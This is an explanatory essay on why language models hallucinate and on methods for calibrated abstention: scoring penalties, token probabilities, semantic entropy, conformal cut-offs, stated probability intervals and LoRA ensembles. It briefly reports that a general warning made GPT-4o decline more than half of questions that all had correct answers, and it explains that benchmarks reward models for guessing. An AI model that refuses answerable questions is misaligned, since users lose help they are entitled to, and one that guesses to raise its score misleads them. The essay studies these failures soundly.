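Kalai and co-authors, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text that includes facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers tune models to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses instead of declining can raise its score but never lower it.

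Take a question on which the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Silence scores zero.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.80 |

Suppose a model knows 600 answers out of 1,000 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With no penalty for wrong answers, it can expect 720 points if it guesses and 600 if it admits what it doesn't know, so admitting it makes the model look much weaker. Guessing stops raising the expected score when the penalty reaches about 0.43 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing lowers the expected score to 440.

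Kalai and co-authors think a few extra hallucination tests won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks to adopt stated penalties for wrong answers. The Intelligence Index does count hallucination, but at half the weight of accuracy on the same test.

### Training against guesses

A developer can put the penalty into the training reward. One way is to have the model state a confidence q with each answer and reward it with

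y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because squared error favours honest reports, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance as q. For the 30% guess, an honest q earns 0.09 on average, while claiming 90% earns −0.27. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would pay 0.30 in either case, so it gives no reason to be honest.

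This reward trains a precise forecast and still pays the model to answer every question, leaving the builder to apply a cut-off to q.

Language models have made some progress in withholding answers, but it is incomplete. He and colleagues trained a model to follow a confidence target, but it still fell well short of a 90% target. On the old version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Argon was 5 points less accurate than the company's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. But its net score was 42, almost level with Astra's 43, because it guessed much less often. The scores don't show how Google reduced guessing, so they aren't evidence for any particular reward.

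### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option numbers can serve as the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured how good this signal is in GPT-4o. The researchers took questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test, and gave each one four answer options. They used 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for the experiment.

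GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time, but its raw probabilities were far too extreme. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 4.1. With only two options, this would turn a raw 99% into about 75%. After the correction, confidence and accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points on average. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 90% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.90). Rescaling can't improve that figure because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

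When given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, GPT-4o answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. Compared with answering every question, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions, but also 337 fewer right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, abstaining improves the score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points.

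A plain cut-off should do much better. If the AUROC of 0.90 holds on the test questions, at least 81% of the 434 answers with the highest confidence must be right, however the probabilities are distributed. If 82 of them were wrong, wrong answers would outrank right ones in more than 10% of pairs, and the AUROC would fall below 0.90. For a builder who can see token probabilities, the baseline to beat is therefore a calibrated cut-off rather than the model's own choice to abstain.

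### Stated confidence and words such as "likely"

Some model providers don't expose token probabilities, so a builder may have to ask the model how sure it is. In the same study, four models each saw their own answer again and rated their confidence in it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with each step covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, but they helped predict when the model would abstain even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity just before it answered and found some information about its confidence that both measures miss.

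The scale matters because a word alone doesn't specify a probability. If a model writes "likely" for anything between 55% and 90%, a user who needs at least a 60% chance of a right answer can't tell whether to act on it. A builder can calibrate the word like any other forecast. If 140 of 200 answers marked "likely" turn out right, the word means about 70% for that model on that kind of question, and possibly something else on another kind.

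Readers may also miss a warning that an answer is doubtful. According to the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), cited in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. A system that withholds a doubtful answer doesn't depend on the reader noticing a warning.

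### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities are harder to use when the model answers in free text, because the same answer can take many forms. "It opened in 1912" and "1912 was the opening year" share the probability that a single wording would otherwise have. Semantic entropy measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output.
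2. Group the answers that mean the same. Usually another model does this, and puts two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups from the share of answers in each.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and words each answer differently. If all ten answers give 1912, the semantic entropy is zero. If eight give 1912 and two give 1915, it is 0.72 bits. If they give ten different years, it is 3.3 bits. Entropy over the wordings would be 3.3 bits in all three cases.

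Measuring semantic entropy requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them. High entropy also doesn't always mean ignorance. A model asked ten times to name a river in France may name ten different rivers, all of them correct. The more dangerous failure is a false answer that the model has learned firmly. It will give that answer all ten times, so the entropy will be zero, just as an ensemble can agree on an error that all its members learned from the same data.

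### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention can use any of these signals as its measure of confidence. It chooses the cut-off to limit the rate of wrong answers. Suppose the builder has 99 questions with known answers and wants the system to answer at most 10% of questions wrongly.

1. Let the model answer all 99, and record its confidence and whether each answer was right.
2. Find the lowest cut-off that leaves at most nine wrong answers above it.
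3. On a new question, give the answer only if its confidence is above the cut-off.

The limit is nine instead of ten because the new answer could also be wrong, which would make ten in 100. If the questions are exchangeable, the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to the new one is at most 10%. As with conformal sets, the guarantee holds even when the signal is poor, but here a poor signal makes the system withhold answers more often.

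The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. GPT-4o would have met a 15% limit, since it answered 13.4% of questions wrongly. But users see only the answers it gave, and 31% of those were wrong. A builder who wants 90% accuracy on the answers given needs a different calculation, and has to check how many questions the system would still answer.

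### Whether confidence causes silence

A model might abstain because its confidence is low, or because the question resembles questions that people often decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares these explanations for GPT-4o. A rise of 0.1 in calibrated confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and form, or how easily a search could retrieve relevant text.

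To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity separately over 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all answered correctly, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted a scaled version of that difference as the model worked on 500 new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7% at the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability shifting from the abstain option to the answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model answered at a given confidence.

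This is good evidence that something the model computes before answering controls whether it abstains. It is less certain that this is confidence alone. The researchers ranked questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the difference they added may partly reflect a simple preference for answering.

The intervention also showed that Gemma's decisions to withhold answers were only weakly related to its errors. When pushed to be cautious, it answered a third of the questions, and 59% of those answers were right. When pushed to be confident, it answered 93%, and 54% of those answers were right. These figures imply that it was right on about half of the extra questions it answered, not much below the 59% it achieved when cautious.

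### What still goes wrong

AA-Omniscience asks each question once, so it can't detect whether a model changes its answer from one day to the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the sensitive subjects. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

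Full Fact found two other faults that are harder to catch with the signals above. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, which sampling won't reveal if every sample relies on the same old text. Several chatbots also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such a question has a right answer for each nation, so the system should list those answers or ask where the user lives rather than abstain.

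Questions with no right answer cause a related problem. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the options add up to 1 even if every option is wrong, so the most plausible wrong one can get a probability of 90%. A Bayesian learner has the same problem when all its hypotheses are false. A general warning can make a model too cautious. When the researchers told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option, it declined more than half, although every question had one. Because the test had no unanswerable questions, it measured caution but couldn't show whether the model recognises them. To find out, a builder has to include both kinds of question and count the refusals on each separately.

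A prompt that sets a confidence threshold can also work on one model and fail on another. The prompt that made GPT-4o follow a stated threshold had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. A threshold in a prompt therefore needs testing with each model and each wording.

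A numerical confidence cut-off can fail on new data even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose a builder tests a model on legal questions, and its answers above 90% confidence are right 95% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, these answers earn 0.5 points each on average. Then the law changes, and answers with the same confidence are right only 70% of the time on new questions. Each now loses 2 points on average. The useful test of credal ensembles and of prompts that ask for a range is whether their intervals widen on questions like these.

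## Interval forecasts from language models

A builder can get a probability interval from a language model by asking the model to state one, or by comparing several versions of the model. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asking models for a lower and an upper probability. Manchingal and colleagues (2026) took the second, treating the outputs of five fine-tuned versions of a model as a credal set. Both groups report gains over simpler methods, but only part of those gains comes from the interval itself.

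### Asking for two probabilities

Yang and colleagues give the model a question with a list of possible answers and ask for a lower and an upper probability for each answer, instead of a single stated confidence. The lower probability is the smallest value the model rates as plausible, and the upper probability is the largest it rates as defensible. If the question comes without options, the model first generates a list of possible answers.

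A program then adds up the lower probabilities. If they total more than 1, no probability distribution can satisfy them all, and the program prompts the model again. The upper probabilities should also total at least 1, but the program doesn't check this because the uncertainty score uses only the lower ones. Bounds can meet both conditions and still include values that no valid distribution could reach. For example, "A: 0.5 to 0.6, B: 0.1 to 0.9" meets both, but B's probability can't be above 0.5 if A's is at least 0.5.

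The uncertainty score for the whole question is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. One of the paper's examples asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together. Suppose one model knows this and another knows little about cricket.

| Answer | Informed model | Uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| England | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Wales | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
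| United Kingdom | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| India | 0 to 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Sum of lower probabilities | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty score | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Neither model can be confident that any single answer is the one the user wants. The informed model is uncertain because the question has several defensible answers, so its score is low.

The score is an upper limit on the diameter of the credal set, since the exact diameter would take too long to compute for a long list of answers. The score can be much higher than the diameter. Suppose three forecasters each rule out a different one of three answers and split their belief evenly between the other two. Every lower probability is then zero, so the score is 1, the same as for complete ignorance, but the diameter is only 0.5. Yang and colleagues measure uncertainty about a single answer by the width of its interval instead.

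### Ambiguous questions and added examples

Yang and colleagues first tested the idea on a puzzle where they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of words transformed by a hidden rule and asked it to transform a new word. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, moved the last letter to the front, and then made each letter lowercase with a fixed probability. More examples can reveal the rule but not which letters of the new word will be lowercase.

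Using 80 examples, the researchers raised the probability of lower case from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty implied by a single stated confidence rose roughly in proportion, while the interval score hardly changed. They then fixed the probability of lower case at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the interval score fell along with the error rate, but the uncertainty implied by the single confidence stayed high.

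This shows that the intervals reflect missing knowledge and are largely unaffected by chance. It doesn't show that the single confidence was wrong, because the researchers ignored capitalization when they marked the answers. For a four-letter word, the most likely exact output has a probability of only 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A model that had learned the rule perfectly could therefore give its exact answer a confidence of 32% and be well calibrated, yet be marked right every time.

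The next tests used real questions and two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took 200 questions from each data set and repeated every test five times. To detect questions with several right answers, they used a different prompt, which asks the model for the most it would pay for a ticket on each answer. A ticket is worth a dollar if its answer is right, and the prices must add up to one dollar. The entropy of the prices measures ambiguity, and it did so better than semantic entropy, asking directly whether the wording was ambiguous, or generating clarifications of the question. But prices that add up to a dollar are a precise forecast, so the result is evidence for asking about every answer, not for asking for intervals.

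The test of whether the model's answer was wrong involved intervals. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open questions, and this test used only the open questions with one right answer.

| Model and test | One confidence | One confidence, after listing four answers | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
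| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

On GPT-5, the three methods perform about equally. On Gemini, the interval beats a single confidence by 0.04 to 0.05. The middle column is the fairer comparison because its method, like the interval prompt, makes the model consider several answers. The interval's lead over that method is only 0.02 to 0.04. Results for the same method typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between repeats.

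In another version, the model gives ordinary probabilities five times, and the lowest and highest for each answer form the interval. This method had the best score of all ten on every GPT-5 test. With Gemini on AmbigQA questions, it scored 0.598, well below the score for a single stated confidence, so a builder can't assume the best method for one model will suit another.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these results do not show whether answers with an interval of "0.6 to 0.8" are right 60% to 80% of the time. A user who treats the numbers as bounds needs to know this.

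Yang and colleagues also compared each model's answers on AmbigQA with those that several decision rules would pick from its stated probabilities. The maximin rule, which here picks the answer with the highest lower probability, matched the models' answers most often, ahead of picking the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. The stated lower bounds therefore fit the models' choices fairly well, although a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The rules also often pick the same answer, since one answer may have both the highest lower and the highest upper probability.

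The interval prompt takes about as much computation as a request for a single confidence. According to the paper, it also has a weakness that more computation won't fix. If the model doesn't generate an alternative answer, its interval can't account for the possibility that the alternative is correct.

### Stated ranges are usually too narrow

Several studies have tested whether language models give wide enough ranges for quantities, rather than for probabilities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical question asked for an estimate, with a 95% interval, of the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

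Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning generally made the intervals wider but did not make them contain the true value significantly more often.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found the same fault in rough numerical estimates, where 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time on average. Newer models still have it. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate causal effects from data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time. Every model tested was weakest at interval calibration, and 72% of the intervals that missed were too narrow rather than in the wrong place.

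Conformal prediction can correct much of this. Hobor and colleagues took questions with known answers and divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval. They found the value that this ratio did not exceed on about 95% of the questions, then multiplied the width of each new interval by that value to get the distance it should extend on each side of the estimate. Suppose a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, which is 4 points wide. If the value is 2.5, the new interval extends 2.5 × 4 = 10 points on each side, from 10% to 30%.

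The repair brought most groups of intervals close to the 95% target. Epstein and colleagues used a similar adjustment to reach 99% and reduced their penalty score, which counts both width and misses, by 54%. Both repairs rely on new questions resembling the old ones. Stretching also widens every interval by the same factor, so it can't add a larger margin for unfamiliar topics than for familiar ones.

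These failures give a builder good reason to check stated probability bounds before relying on them. They do not prove that those bounds are also too narrow, because a range for a quantity can come from a single probability distribution.

### Whether a stated interval reflects anything inside the model

A model could make up an interval on request, and the width would then be no evidence of what it knows. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, studied where a single stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They replaced the model's internal activity at the line break just after an answer with activity from another question. The stated confidence fell if the other question had a low confidence and rose if it had a high one, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The model therefore forms a confidence signal as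 it finishes an answer, before anyone asks for it.

The model's internal activity contains information about its stated confidence beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal activity explained 38%.

These experiments concern a single confidence value, which a model could turn into an interval by adding the same margin every time, without adding any information. A builder can test for this by giving the model a relevant document and asking for the interval again. If width reflects missing knowledge, wide intervals should move further than narrow ones with the same midpoint. The letter puzzle is partial evidence that width does reflect missing knowledge, because its intervals responded to added examples and not to chance.

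A small model's stated confidence may not reflect the information it has about whether it is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. A builder using models of this size therefore has to get the interval by some means other than asking the model for it.

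### Reading five versions as a set

Manchingal and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained five small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, to produce five versions of the model. They trained each adapter on a different random sample of the same data, with different settings. The lowest and highest probabilities that the five versions give to an answer form its interval, and interval dominance determines whether the system commits to one answer.

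On multiple-choice questions, the system needs only the probabilities of the first token. In free text, the first token can mislead. One passage in the tests describes the festival of Diwali, and the question asks what families make for the event. The five Llama versions gave these probabilities to the likeliest first tokens:

| First token | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
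|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |

The lower probability of "special" is 0.029 and the upper probability of "Special" is 0.847, so neither dominates. The system can't choose between them, although the versions differ only in a capital letter. For free text, it therefore compares whole answers.

1. It extends partial answers one token at a time and records the probability that each version gives them. It drops a partial answer once every version gives it a lower probability than some finished answer has at worst. It follows at most eight partial answers at a time.
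2. It groups finished answers that all five versions judge to mean the same, and adds up their probabilities for each version.
3. It works out how much probability each version has left for answers that the system never wrote out. Nobody knows what those answers mean, so it adds this remainder to every meaning's probability before taking the upper bound.
4. It commits to a meaning whose lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other meaning. The lower probability must also be at least as large as the largest remainder, in case the unwritten answers all share some other meaning.

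In the Diwali example, the finished answers all had the same meaning. The versions gave that meaning probabilities from 0.776 to 0.872, so the largest remainder was 0.224. The system committed to that meaning, which included the right answer, "special holiday meals".

The paper presents this rule as having no threshold, but it nearly has one. If every version gives a meaning more than 50%, that meaning must win, because everything else, including the unwritten answers, has less than 50% in every version. A meaning can also win with less if the remaining probability is scattered over many others, but that happened in only 9 of 2,250 test questions. In practice, then, the system answers when the lower probability is at least 50%, which is the maximin decision if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

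A builder who faces a higher penalty can raise that threshold. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, Llama answered 16% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and got all of those right. With the original rule, it answered 40% and got 95% of those right.

### Replacing the passage

The models answered far fewer questions when the researchers replaced the relevant passage with a different one. Gemma answered 47.6% of 250 CoQA questions when it had the right passage, and 96% of those answers were correct. With a different passage, it answered nine questions (3.6%) and got three right. The share answered fell from 40.4% to 3.6% for Llama and from 30.8% to 7.6% for Qwen.

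The averaged ensemble shows how much of this is due to the intervals. It uses the same five versions but takes the mean of their probabilities and abstains when the entropy is too high. With its cut-off set so that it answered the same share of the original questions as the set did, 47.6% for Gemma, it answered between 7% and 8% when given the wrong passages. Averaging thus produced about 40 of the 44 percentage points of the fall on Gemma, and reading the five versions as a set instead roughly halved the number of unsupported answers that remained. On Qwen, the averaged ensemble answered no more of the questions with the wrong passages than the set did.

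Manchingal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they use several uncertainty scores to tell wrong passages from right ones: "The ensemble, not the readout, is what separates corrupted from clean context".

### What the set adds to the average

In the paper's most useful comparison, every method answers the 80% of questions it is most confident about. With Gemma on CoQA, accuracy was 0.850 for the set and 0.845 for the average. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, accuracy was 0.915 for the set and 0.920 for the average when the model also saw a relevant passage. Each figure covers 200 answers, so the set got one more question right than the average on CoQA and one fewer on TriviaQA.

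Other results for Gemma show where the larger gains come from. The table gives the number of right answers out of 200.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 159 | 142 | 147 |
| One fine-tuned version, scored with random variations of its added weights | 167 | 180 | 151 |
| Five versions, averaged | 169 | 184 | 167 |
| Five versions, as a set | 170 | 183 | 169 |

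When the model has a passage to read, most of the improvement appears with the first fine-tuned version. Without a passage, most of it comes from using five versions instead of one. The step from average to set never changes the total by more than two answers. (In this comparison, the averaged ensemble gives the answer that the set method chose, so the test covers how well each method ranks questions and not which answers it picks.)

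Across the 15 combinations of three models and five test conditions, the set was more accurate than the better of two averaged scores ten times and less accurate five times. Its largest lead over averaged entropy was on CoQA with Qwen, at 0.825 to 0.743. Ranking the same averaged ensemble by how much its members disagree, instead of by entropy, raised its score to 0.790 and closed more than half of the gap. As with image classifiers, the choice of uncertainty measure can matter more than the choice between a set and an average.

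The interval rule is more useful for deciding how many answers to show when the system can't commit to one. On CoQA with Gemma, it showed an average of 2.65 meanings, and the right one was among them 90% of the time. Always showing the averaged ensemble's top three included the right one 89% of the time. The averaged ensemble also reached 90% when it showed as many meanings as the interval rule did on each question, so the rule improved the length of the lists but not their contents. The paper does not compare the rule with conformal prediction sets, which also vary in length from question to question.

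### Agreement on an error, silence and cost

All five versions share one base model. If that model learned something false, the versions may all repeat it, which would make the interval narrow and wrong. Using different base models could expose some of these errors, though models trained on similar text may share them.

The multiple-choice results show the effect of too much agreement. Manchingal and colleagues grouped questions by the midpoint of the answer's interval, then checked whether each group's accuracy lay between its average lower and upper probabilities. It did in 24 of 30 groups without any calibration, but the intervals were 0.40 to 0.48 wide on average across groups, which makes the check easy to pass. The most confident group in each test had much narrower intervals and held 58% to 88% of the questions. In four of the six tests, this group's accuracy fell below the lower bound.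 For Qwen on the harder exam, for example, the interval was 0.96 to 1.00 and the accuracy was 0.94, a small error that affects most of the system's answers.

Versions of a model can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Gemma's versions committed to an answer on 97.2% of harmful requests, compared with 38.4% of ordinary ones, because they had all learned to refuse harmful requests.

Disagreement among versions of a model can be just as uninformative. On TriviaQA with a passage, the rule answered only three of 250 questions each for Llama and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen, although the system's best answer was right 76% to 86% of the time. One version had learned to write answers in lower case while the others used capitals, so the search filled up with different spellings and left about 80% of the probability on answers it never wrote out. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one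 subtracts one, Gemma's three correct answers score 3 points. The averaged ensemble, answering 80% of the questions, would have scored 168, with 184 right and 16 wrong.

This cautious approach is also slower than semantic entropy. For a CoQA question, writing out the answers took 7 to 12 seconds and comparing their meanings took another 5 to 12, while computing semantic entropy from 16 samples took 2 to 3 seconds. The averaged ensemble needs the same five versions and takes just as long to write out answers. Multiple-choice questions take much less time, because each version runs only once and doesn't write out an answer.

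Neither the interval prompt nor the five-version method appears to have been independently replicated yet. The largest model in the five-version tests has 9 billion parameters. To use the method on a larger model, a builder would have to train several versions of it and see each version's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't allow. An outside assessor can still put an interval around a model's overall failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of priors, but the system can't use that interval to decide which questions to leave unanswered.
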